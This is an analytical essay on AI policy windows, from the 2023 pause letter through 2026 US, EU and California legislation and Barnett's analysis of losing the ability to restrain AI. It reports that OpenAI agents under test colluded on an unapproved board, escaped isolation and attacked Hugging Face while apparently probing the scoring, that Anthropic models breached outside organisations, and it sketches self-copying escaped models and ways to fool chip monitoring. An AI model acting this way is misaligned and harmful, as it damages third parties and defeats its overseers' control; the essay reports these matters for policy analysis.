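The first big push for AI regulation after ChatGPT was an open letter of 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released a much stronger model, GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. It also proposed measures to follow, including dedicated regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, outside audits and liability for harm. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it.

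No laboratory paused. Six months later, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly hoped to make it respectable to ask whether AI companies should slow down. His staff had sounded more hopeful at the time, describing a pause by the competing companies as their "central hope" in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Tegmark may have lowered his goal after missing it, but the same document also mentioned a second aim, to channel political will towards slower measures.

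The FAQs cite the Asilomar conference as a precedent, but the comparison is weak on the most important point, which is who could stop the work. Some of the biologists who signed the 1974 letter could have done the experiments themselves, and one public agency funded much of the field. The published list of prominent signatories to the pause letter includes the head of Stability AI and a few researchers at Google's DeepMind, but nobody who ran DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Elon Musk signed in March, and in November his new company, xAI, attended an international summit as a developer of frontier models.

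A year after the letter, the institute's executive director conceded in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He welcomed the government action that had followed but thought the most powerful systems were still largely ungoverned. It is hard to tell how much of that action the letter caused. ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed both politicians and the signatories, so the letter and the new rules may have had a common cause, which is the problem David Waldner raised about critical junctures. The European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021, before either model existed.

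### An order that lasted less than fifteen months

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva et al., 2025) analyses 150 AI-related bills from the Congress of 2023–24. That Congress passed no law on frontier models, so Biden based the order's main reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, an old statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

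The full text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also covers jobs, civil rights and privacy. It mostly required frontier developers to provide information. They would have to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to find a model's dangerous behaviour. Early reports would have to cover any tests of whether a model could make biological weapons easier to acquire, find software flaws or copy itself. These provisions did not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

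The order defined the models it was worried about by what they could do, such as helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could measure that reliably, so until officials had set better conditions the order used computing power. The reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if they learned mainly from biological sequence data. They also applied to any cluster of closely connected machines with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. The two main thresholds fit together:

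10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

The smallest cluster covered by the order could reach the threshold for a model in less than 12 days at full theoretical speed, or in about 29 days at 40 per cent of that speed.

Rules based on computing power have a technical window, which lasts as long as dangerous abilities require huge clusters that few companies own and that Tegmark thought inspectors could detect from space. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need an eighth of that in 2026, and its developer would no longer have to report it. The order required the commerce secretary to update the conditions regularly, which would have helped, much as the ozone treaty's members could tighten its limits without signing a new treaty.

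President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to a note in the legal database Counsel Stack. In another order later that month, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one (Federal Register, 2025). A president can undo an executive order with a signature, and nobody powerful had come to depend on the one Trump revoked. Rules without a statute behind them can last much longer, as the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines did, but the scientists bound by those guidelines had largely written them.

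### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, politicians and company executives met at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). In it, they called this "a unique moment to act" and acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. They promised to study the risks together, develop policies suited to their own circumstances and meet again in 2024. Unlike the Vienna Convention on ozone, the declaration had no procedure for adding binding limits later.

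A smaller group went somewhat further on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the European Union and leading AI companies supported testing frontier models before and after release, with governments taking a growing role. China had signed the declaration but was not in this group. The governments said only that they planned to invest in testing and work together on it.

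The most concrete result was the British AI Safety Institute, which ministers described to the UK Parliament as the first in the world. Its first task was to prepare tests for the models due the following year. The United States set up its own institute, and other governments followed. The British institute continued after a change of government and was renamed the AI Security Institute. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

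### The European law

The Commission's original draft of the EU AI Act concentrated on high-risk uses, such as software for choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. General-purpose models were hard to fit into this scheme because the same model can write poems and sort job applications. The Future of Life Institute wanted developers of these models to meet the same requirements as developers of high-risk systems. Large technology companies were lobbying to keep the models out of the law altogether, according to a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, summarised in the institute's newsletter (Akhil, 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*).

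The final act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training material. The act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025. In its *2024 Annual Report* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, celebrates the act as a historic milestone that the institute itself helped to shape.

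Most of the duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026. On 27 July, less than a week before the deadline, an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules that politicians hurriedly added after ChatGPT's release therefore took effect first, while industry won more time to comply with the rules the Commission had drafted before the release.

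### One signature short in California

In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to send safety plans to the state's attorney general, be able to switch off models under their direct control, and accept liability for some harms (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, also lists annual audits, incident reports within 72 hours and a new state board. Both chambers had passed the bill by 29 August, according to its enrolled text (California Legislature, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). Much of Silicon Valley opposed it, including OpenAI (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile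 AI Bill*, 2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, which could give the public a false sense of security because a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. It also objected that the bill would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. Both objections treat size as a poor measure of danger, though meeting the first would broaden the bill and meeting the second would narrow it. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he promised to keep working on a law.

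SB 1047 was a near miss by Capoccia and Kelemen's standard. The legislature had passed it, and only Governor Newsom's veto kept it from becoming law. California could probably have enforced much of it, since by the count Newsom cited the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But the duty to switch off a model covered only models the developer still controlled, not copies of weights that a company had already published.

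### Leicht's case that advocates moved too soon

Two months after the veto, Anton Leicht, who worked on AI policy at the think tank KIRA, judged the campaign a disappointment. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), he argued that the window had been too small for the ambitions of the people trying to use it. SB 1047 had failed, Biden's order was in danger, and the EU's law was unpopular in the member states that mattered most for AI. France's government had become openly hostile to safety efforts. He thought Britain was the exception, because its new Labour government had mostly kept its predecessor's commitments. He doubted that comprehensive safety legislation was much more likely to pass by 2028, say, than if nobody had tried.

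Part of his explanation is timing. ChatGPT brought political attention before models had most of the abilities that worried safety advocates, so the advocates asked for rules against dangers that did not yet exist. Companies would notice the paperwork at once. The benefit would be preventing a disaster some years later, and hardly anyone's life would noticeably improve in the meantime. Such a policy has few natural supporters and is easy to organise against.

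To win support for AI regulation, advocates had to describe frightening possibilities. Leicht says they usually hedged their claims carefully, but the hedges got lost in short meetings and press coverage. In his example, some officials came away thinking the risk that AI would help someone engineer a pathogen was more urgent than the facts justified. When studies suggested that existing models gave only limited help, the groups that had stressed the danger lost credibility. That would make later, better-founded warnings harder to believe. Leicht's account is plausible, but he names no official who changed their mind and cites no survey, and experiments on false alarms can test only part of his claim.

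Leicht thought advocates' choice of allies made things worse. In Brussels they mainly wanted the rules on general-purpose models, but when the AI Act seemed about to collapse they had to defend all of it, including parts that industry and right-wing parties disliked. In California, support from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA let critics portray SB 1047 as an attempt to protect jobs from AI. Industry support was also a liability, because when AI companies favoured testing requirements, other critics accused them of writing the rules to suit themselves. Many opponents of SB 1047 kept fighting even after its supporters had made substantial concessions. Leicht expected these opponents to be more effective next time, since they now knew one another and had rehearsed their arguments.

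He thought advocates should have used the window to build institutions. The AI safety institutes had met little resistance, acquired expertise and mostly stayed out of party politics. If governments had funded them better and given them a firm legal basis, the institutes could have offered trusted advice when the dangers became more concrete and another window opened.

Leicht wrote that if 2023 was the only chance, advocates should probably have pushed harder. He also granted that his case is weaker if AI advances in sudden jumps, without medium-sized accidents to serve as a warning first. Signatories of the pause letter could therefore accept nearly everything he wrote about political costs and still reject his advice if they doubted there would be another chance.

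### What came back

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to put its recommendations into law, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The law took effect in January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, calls SB 1047 the stricter of the two bills.

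| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Required | Required |
| Ability to switch models off | Required | Not required |
| Annual outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| New state oversight board | Yes | No |
| Plans for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 also extends protection for whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, which describes it as the first state law specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois legislators then passed SB 315. By June 2026 the newsletter in which Akhil had announced the pause letter was describing SB 315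 as the strongest AI safety bill in America, again a campaigner's judgement.

On the day of the veto, SB 1047's sponsors claimed that the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Although this could have been the usual consolation after a defeat, there is good evidence that the failure helped later legislation in California. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 traces the new bill from the veto through the working group and its report. SB 1047 also forced Newsom to say publicly that he wanted some kind of law, which made it awkward for him to veto a milder one.

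The same analysis calls SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than the bill it replaced, which fits Leicht's argument fairly well. Supporters got a law through by giving up most of what had provoked the opposition. They might have passed a transparency law a year earlier, in 2024, if they had asked for one first. But SB 53 may have seemed moderate only because people remembered SB 1047. Neither possibility can be tested, and New York and Illinois don't settle the question, because their legislators were also reacting to models that had become much more capable since 2023.

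Leicht's strongest prediction, that organised opponents would do better next time, proved wrong in California, at least for a modest bill, SB 53. His doubts about comprehensive legislation look more accurate so far. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how they address catastrophic risks, but it would not by itself stop them from releasing a dangerous model. His preferred alternative has a mixed record. Britain's AI safety institute lasted, but the American one changed with the administration, as he had feared, because Congress had never given it a secure legal basis.

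He was right that another window would open, and it soon did. By August 2026 the Future of Life Institute's newsletter was describing a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI as the most urgent warning yet. The state laws were already passing by then, so they should not be credited to that incident.

### Whether the chance had already gone

Some people think all of this came too late. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, compares AI with the internet, which began in 1969 as a US Defense Department project. Public agencies and universities designed the internet's basic protocols, so governments kept some influence over how it worked even after private firms arrived in the 1990s. By contrast, private companies built the foundations of modern AI with their own money and for their own purposes. Kim cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that nearly 90 per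 cent of notable models released in 2024 came from industry. On this view, governments had lost influence over the technology and the ability to see where it was heading before they began to discuss how to govern it.

The loss of visibility was real, and Biden's reporting rules were an attempt to recover some of it. But Kim does not identify a moment when a government could have chosen differently. In her account, the commercial value of machine learning was obvious early on, and a few firms already had the data and talent, and later the computing power. That sounds more like a gradual change than a missed window. A stronger public role would not have guaranteed a better result either. The US government was involved in nuclear power from the beginning, but the navy's need for a submarine engine still strongly influenced which reactor everyone bought.

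Kim's own example of good regulation also suggests that the decisive chance had not passed. When genetically modified crops reached farms in the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply and who had to show that they were safe, without having built the technology or trying to compete with the companies that had. She wants governments to do the same for AI by setting terms for its use in public services, infrastructure, employment and credit. The EU lists several of these uses as high-risk, and its rules for them will now start in December 2027 at the earliest.

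## The push for a United States AI law in 2026

By the summer of 2026, California and New York had adopted rules for frontier AI, but Congress had not. Then AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into other organisations' computers while developers were testing the agents. This gave campaigners several visible harms to point to, when they had none in 2023.

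In the best-known case, on 11–13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

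In early September people inside the companies added their own warnings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he had resigned partly because the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as quoted in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). AI-related shares fell worldwide the following Monday.

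### From an open window to a standstill

OpenAI had already asked Congress on 9 September to pass mandatory national safety requirements before it adjourned. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, made the request in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) and wrote that the window was open "for now".

The title of Lehane's statement refers to a policy window, but he also describes a closing technical window, the time left to set up safeguards "before AI capabilities outpace the institutions responsible for governing them". He gives no reason to think the two would close together, and the policy window turned out to be much shorter.

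The next day, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. The main negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the commerce committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. By 11 September, Gold had reported a dispute over how far the bill should go, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. There was little time to settle it, because the House would sit for only one week before the 3 November elections and the Senate for three, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

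The president and the speaker of the House then came out against a law. On 14 September, President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The next day, Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could "self-police", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In the spring, Johnson had called inaction "unacceptable" and spoken of an open window for American leadership in AI, in an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. He was discussing a White House framework that aimed to replace the growing patchwork of state rules with a light national standard.

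On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window before the elections as "essentially shut". John Kennedy, a Republican senator, planned to ask that day for unanimous consent to a short bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems. Any one senator can block such a request. Kennedy thought a broader AI bill was impossible before the elections and unlikely in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

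The report that the window had shut came only six days after the report of momentum. The negotiators may have had a real chance for longer, since their talks built on earlier work, but nobody outside the negotiations had seen an agreed text.

Also on 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. It was voluntary and relied largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety, though it left room for later regulation, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The accord could have closed the window in the way Kingdon described, by making the matter seem dealt with, and opponents of a law could now cite it. But the Senate talks had already stalled before it was signed, so it can't explain why they stalled.

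### California's bills

State legislators could pass AI bills without persuading Trump or Johnson. By 9 September California's legislature had passed four more and sent them to Governor Newsom. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. SB 1119 would require age checks, risk assessments and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use. AB 1864 would require companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that produce it, to follow federal screening standards.

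OpenAI endorsed all four. Lehane admitted that the company had not supported some of them before and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. He hoped that states would converge on similar rules, which Congress could later adopt as a national standard.

The first two bills address a practical problem for Congress. Several federal proposals would require independent audits, but the requirement would achieve little until competent auditors exist and someone has decided who counts as independent. California could start on both tasks without waiting for Congress.

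### What the federal bills would require

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the main House bills. The Senate negotiators never published their bill, so what is known of its terms comes from aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters.

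| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Republican, and Trahan, Democrat) | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents, undergo independent audits | The commerce secretary, by emergency order, if the risk is catastrophic and imminent |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Take reasonable precautions against catastrophic harm and prove it on request | The government, though companies could go to court (still under discussion in September) |
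| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Democrat, and Moran, Republican) | Keep the technical ability to shut systems down | The homeland security secretary, when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents |
| Kennedy's bill | Include a kill switch | The company |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, independent, and Casar, Democrat) | Pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists, and never release superintelligence | Congress, through the ban itself |

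Another bill, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Hawley said that officials already did some of this testing informally and that he wanted to make sure it continued. Two other bills would let courts hold developers and operators liable when their AI agents hack somebody.

A kill switch would probably have done little to stop the Hugging Face attack, because the attack ended on 13 July and OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely source until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). With mandatory reporting, officials would have learned of the attack, but only afterwards. The Senate's duty of care might have done more to prevent it, if courts decided that reasonable precautions included properly isolating agents during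 tests. But Reuters could not establish what the negotiators meant by "reasonable".

The most persistent dispute was over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states for three years from putting new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, proposed that the federal law override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not accepted her changes by the end of the month.

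Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to the original clause because "three years is a lifetime in AI". At the same event, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, said that conflicting state rules were especially expensive for small firms. Fiefia's argument is stronger for frontier safety, because the affected companies are few and rich, and a rule written in 2026 might miss the main danger of 2028. Schruers's point matters more for rules about ordinary AI products. Under Trahan's version, somebody would have to decide whether a state law was more protective than the federal one, which would be hard if the state law required more frequent audits but accepted auditors who were less independent.

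### Which stream was missing

In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream was strong in September. The agent attacks had damaged outside organisations, insiders were resigning publicly, and 64 per cent of Americans said in an AP-NORC poll that month that AI was developing too fast. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the attacks when they asked congressional leaders for a vote.

The policy stream also had plenty of proposals, but Roll Call found that no bill had a critical mass of support. Trahan and Obernolte had announced a draft in June, before the attack on Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), but its clause preempting state laws put off some Democrats and safety campaigners. The senators with the most power to arrange a vote were still negotiating their own draft.

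The politics stream was the weakest. The public mood favoured regulation and so, unusually, did several of the companies. But for a bill to become law, Johnson also had to schedule a vote and Trump had to sign it, and both were opposed. Even Republican senators showed little urgency, and several said their policy lunch on 15 September had not covered AI regulation in any depth.

A finished bill with broad support might have changed Johnson's mind, or at least embarrassed him, so the unfinished drafting may have mattered more than it seems. Nobody can tell, because no bill got far enough to test him. But even a draft ready on 9 September would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, time on the House schedule in its one remaining week, and the signature of a president who was calling the danger a hoax. September 2026 was a good time to get AI onto the agenda, but there is little sign that Congress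 could have passed a serious law that month.

Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, points out that the parties in Congress now cooperate mostly in crises, which is close to the Chatham House argument about international rules. His examples are the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns that Congress passed after the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. But the infrastructure law came ten months after the attack and the other two about a year and a half after it, under a president who supported all three. Given that record, it was unrealistic to expect an AI law within weeks of the summer's incidents, and a failure in September is weak evidence of whether the incidents will eventually lead to one.

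### What the elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They gained nine Senate seats, the most in a midterm since 1958, for a final result of 56 to 44 (KSL, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*, 2026). By 1 December they led the House by at least 259 to 173 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

From January, Democrats will therefore choose the House committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote, so Johnson will no longer be able to keep an AI bill off the floor. Passing a bill in the Senate will also be easier, because the new Democratic majority will need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes, whereas in September the Republicans needed at least seven Democrats.

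The veto is a much higher barrier. Overriding it takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat supported a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. After the election, Trump said he had "total veto power" and posted a picture of a red cap with "VETO" on it, though he also said he was open to good ideas (Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026)).

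Majorities of that size are possible on some subjects close to AI. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. This was only a vote to proceed, and it concerned electricity costs, which legislators of both parties hear about from constituents. It is weak evidence of how Republicans would vote on an order to shut down a model.

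The election was not a clear mandate for frontier safety either. The evidence that voters wanted action on data centres is stronger than the evidence that they wanted audits of frontier models. Voters approved more than 40 measures to restrict data centres. In one exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but the question combined the two subjects, and a voter could name several major factors. Associated Press' *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (2026) describes voters who blamed the administration for high costs and wanted more checks on the president.

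The Democrats had not agreed on a bill by early December. On 4 December the Associated Press found no clear consensus on which ideas would go into a law, whether it should override state rules, or whether the Senate needed a new AI committee. According to Lau and colleagues, some of the Democrats due to chair existing committees were lobbying against new AI committees to keep the subject for themselves. More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. The AI measure with the best prospects before January was a limit on chip exports to China, which House leaders from both parties wanted to add to the annual defence bill.

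### Whether to take an imperfect law

OpenAI argues that no first law will be perfect and that waiting is now the greater risk. Lehane wants requirements that are based on what models can do and that officials would strengthen as the technology changes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had already complained that political institutions move slowly, comparing them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

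The ozone treaty partly supports this argument. Its modest first cuts were soon out of date, but it had a procedure for tightening them. An AI statute would need a similar procedure, such as requiring an agency to update the rules. Without one, a weak federal law that overrode the states could be worse than no law, because it would stop California from correcting the law's weaknesses and Congress might not return to the subject for years. Whether to accept an imperfect bill therefore depends heavily on its revision and preemption clauses.

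*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that divided government is an opportunity to pass a narrow law that also limits the president, because the veto will block heavy regulation. Cato's main worry is that an administration could use a power to shut down dangerous models to punish companies it dislikes, and it cites the recent treatment of Anthropic. It wants officials to convince a judge before shutting down any model, with a faster procedure for emergencies. The Senate draft would instead have left it to companies to challenge a decision in court.

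Cato also wants a clear threshold for action and gives the example of a draft bill from Anthropic, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage. This definition specifies how much harm counts, but officials acting in advance would still have to estimate its likelihood, and most of the arguments would be about that. Cato's concern about arbitrary power is still a good reason for judicial review, and Democrats who distrust Trump may share it.

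Its political forecast is less well supported. A veto threat can just as easily lead to no law as to a narrow one. Trump has not said he would sign the kind of law Cato describes, and he might be especially reluctant to sign one that limited his own powers.

Others suspect the companies want rules mainly for their own benefit. OpenAI opposed California's stricter bill in 2024. Its president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that had raised $125 million to oppose candidates who favoured regulation (GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*). A national law could also spare the company from stricter state ones. Trump was also suspicious, and asked on social media when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them.

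Lehane's proposals don't fit the simplest version of this charge, in which big firms use regulation to burden small ones. He would apply the frontier requirements only to a handful of well-funded laboratories, including OpenAI, and exempt start-ups. The fund's money also came before his September statement, so it doesn't show that the statement was insincere. OpenAI's position on preemption would be a better test. The suspicion will look weaker if the company supports Trahan's new clause, which keeps stricter state laws, and stronger if it lobbies for the old one. A rule can still be good when its supporters have selfish motives, as DuPont's support for the ozone treaty shows.

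In early December, a group called Irreplaceable began campaigning to halt all frontier AI development, partly to give Congress time to write a good law at its usual speed. But a mandatory halt would itself require a law or an agreement among competing companies.

### Leicht's forecast

Anton Leicht thought that safety advocates had moved too soon in 2023 and 2024. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, published in his newsletter *Threading the Needle* on 8 January 2026, Leicht (2026) expected deadlock until the midterms and a brief window soon after the new Congress was sworn in. He thought the window would close around late 2027, when the presidential primary campaign got going. He advised people on every side to spend 2026 preparing.

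He was right about the deadlock, although the pressure for a law became much greater than he had described. His explanation holds up less well. He expected Democrats to block a deal because they could get better terms, and more of the credit, in the next Congress. Democrats may have had that in mind, but Klobuchar kept negotiating until late September, and the most visible obstacles were Trump, Johnson and the calendar.

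He also thought Trump would probably sign a bill that Congress passed, because rejecting a rare consensus would hurt Vice President Vance's chances of succeeding him. Trump's remarks since September suggest otherwise, and Reuters read them as an indication that he wouldn't sign new rules. But no AI safety bill has reached Trump yet, and he could change his mind if many Republicans voted for one.

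No one can judge the rest of the forecast until the new Congress meets in January. Some people close to the debate share Leicht's optimism. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press that the next Congress had "real dealmaking potential", mainly because the public was paying more attention and states were passing laws. But Leicht also warned that if members wrote a law because they felt they had to do something, it could easily combine broad preemption with rules that barely affected frontier models.

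His forecast is unusual in giving rough dates for both the opening and the closing of a window, so it can be tested. It will be wrong if Congress passes nothing substantial in 2027, or if its main AI law comes in the middle of the 2028 campaign. If a law passes on his schedule, the forecast will be right, but it will take longer to find out whether the law changed what the companies do.

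## Points of no return claimed for advanced AI

Some writers on AI believe it is approaching a point of no return, after which nobody could recover some option without unacceptable sacrifices. They make this claim about two different options. One is governments' ability to restrain AI development if they decide to. If Congress passes no AI law in 2027, a later Congress can try again, but they think a law passed in 2030 might come too late to control the technology. The other option is people's ability to change their values and institutions, which some researchers think advanced AI could take away for a very long time.

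### What it would take to stop

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases his analysis on an international agreement he helped draft. Governments that signed it would ban any training run above a fixed amount of computation. To enforce the ban, they would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and track every new chip from the factory. They would also restrict research that could defeat the limit, such as methods for training one model on many scattered machines, and let rival governments check their compliance. People could keep using existing models, which Barnett thinks are not dangerous enough to need such controls.

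Barnett focuses on training because running a finished model takes little equipment. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The best openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Developers also make many copies of a model while training it, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. So once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips. If the model escaped and could copy itself from server to server, governments might have to consider the last resorts in a RAND study that Barnett cites, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet, though he thinks even those might fail.

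Barnett lists 15 ways to lose the option of restraint, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Ways to fool the monitoring |
| The training limit | More efficient training; new methods, including running models for longer | Training across scattered machines; failure of research restrictions | |
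| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run by itself | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

He doesn't explain how he arrived at the ratings, and he is more pessimistic in the text than in the table about existing chips, whose spread he says might be "effectively irreversible". All five changes that he rates almost impossible to reverse consist of knowledge or software, such as published training methods, that people can copy and cannot unlearn. Three of the four reversible ones are political. For example, a government that refuses inspectors may change its mind after an election or a scare.

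The ratings describe whether people could undo a change, not whether the change would make restraint impossible. For example, every improvement in training methods is permanent, but no single improvement so far has made a limit on computation useless. The 15 pathways also overlap. According to Barnett, six of the seven in the first two groups could lead directly to a dangerous model, and the seventh, failure of research restrictions, could cause three of the others.

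### How long a limit would last

Engineers keep finding ways to train a model of the same ability with less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor *g* each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor *F* is

years = ln F ÷ ln g

Barnett reports estimates from 3 to 60 for *g*, the factor by which the computation needed for a given ability falls each year. If a dangerous ability requires 100 times as much computation as the limit allows, it would come within the limit after about 4.2 years at the lower estimate and about 1.1 years at the higher one. The shorter period is less than the time between the signing of the ozone treaty and its first freeze on CFCs.

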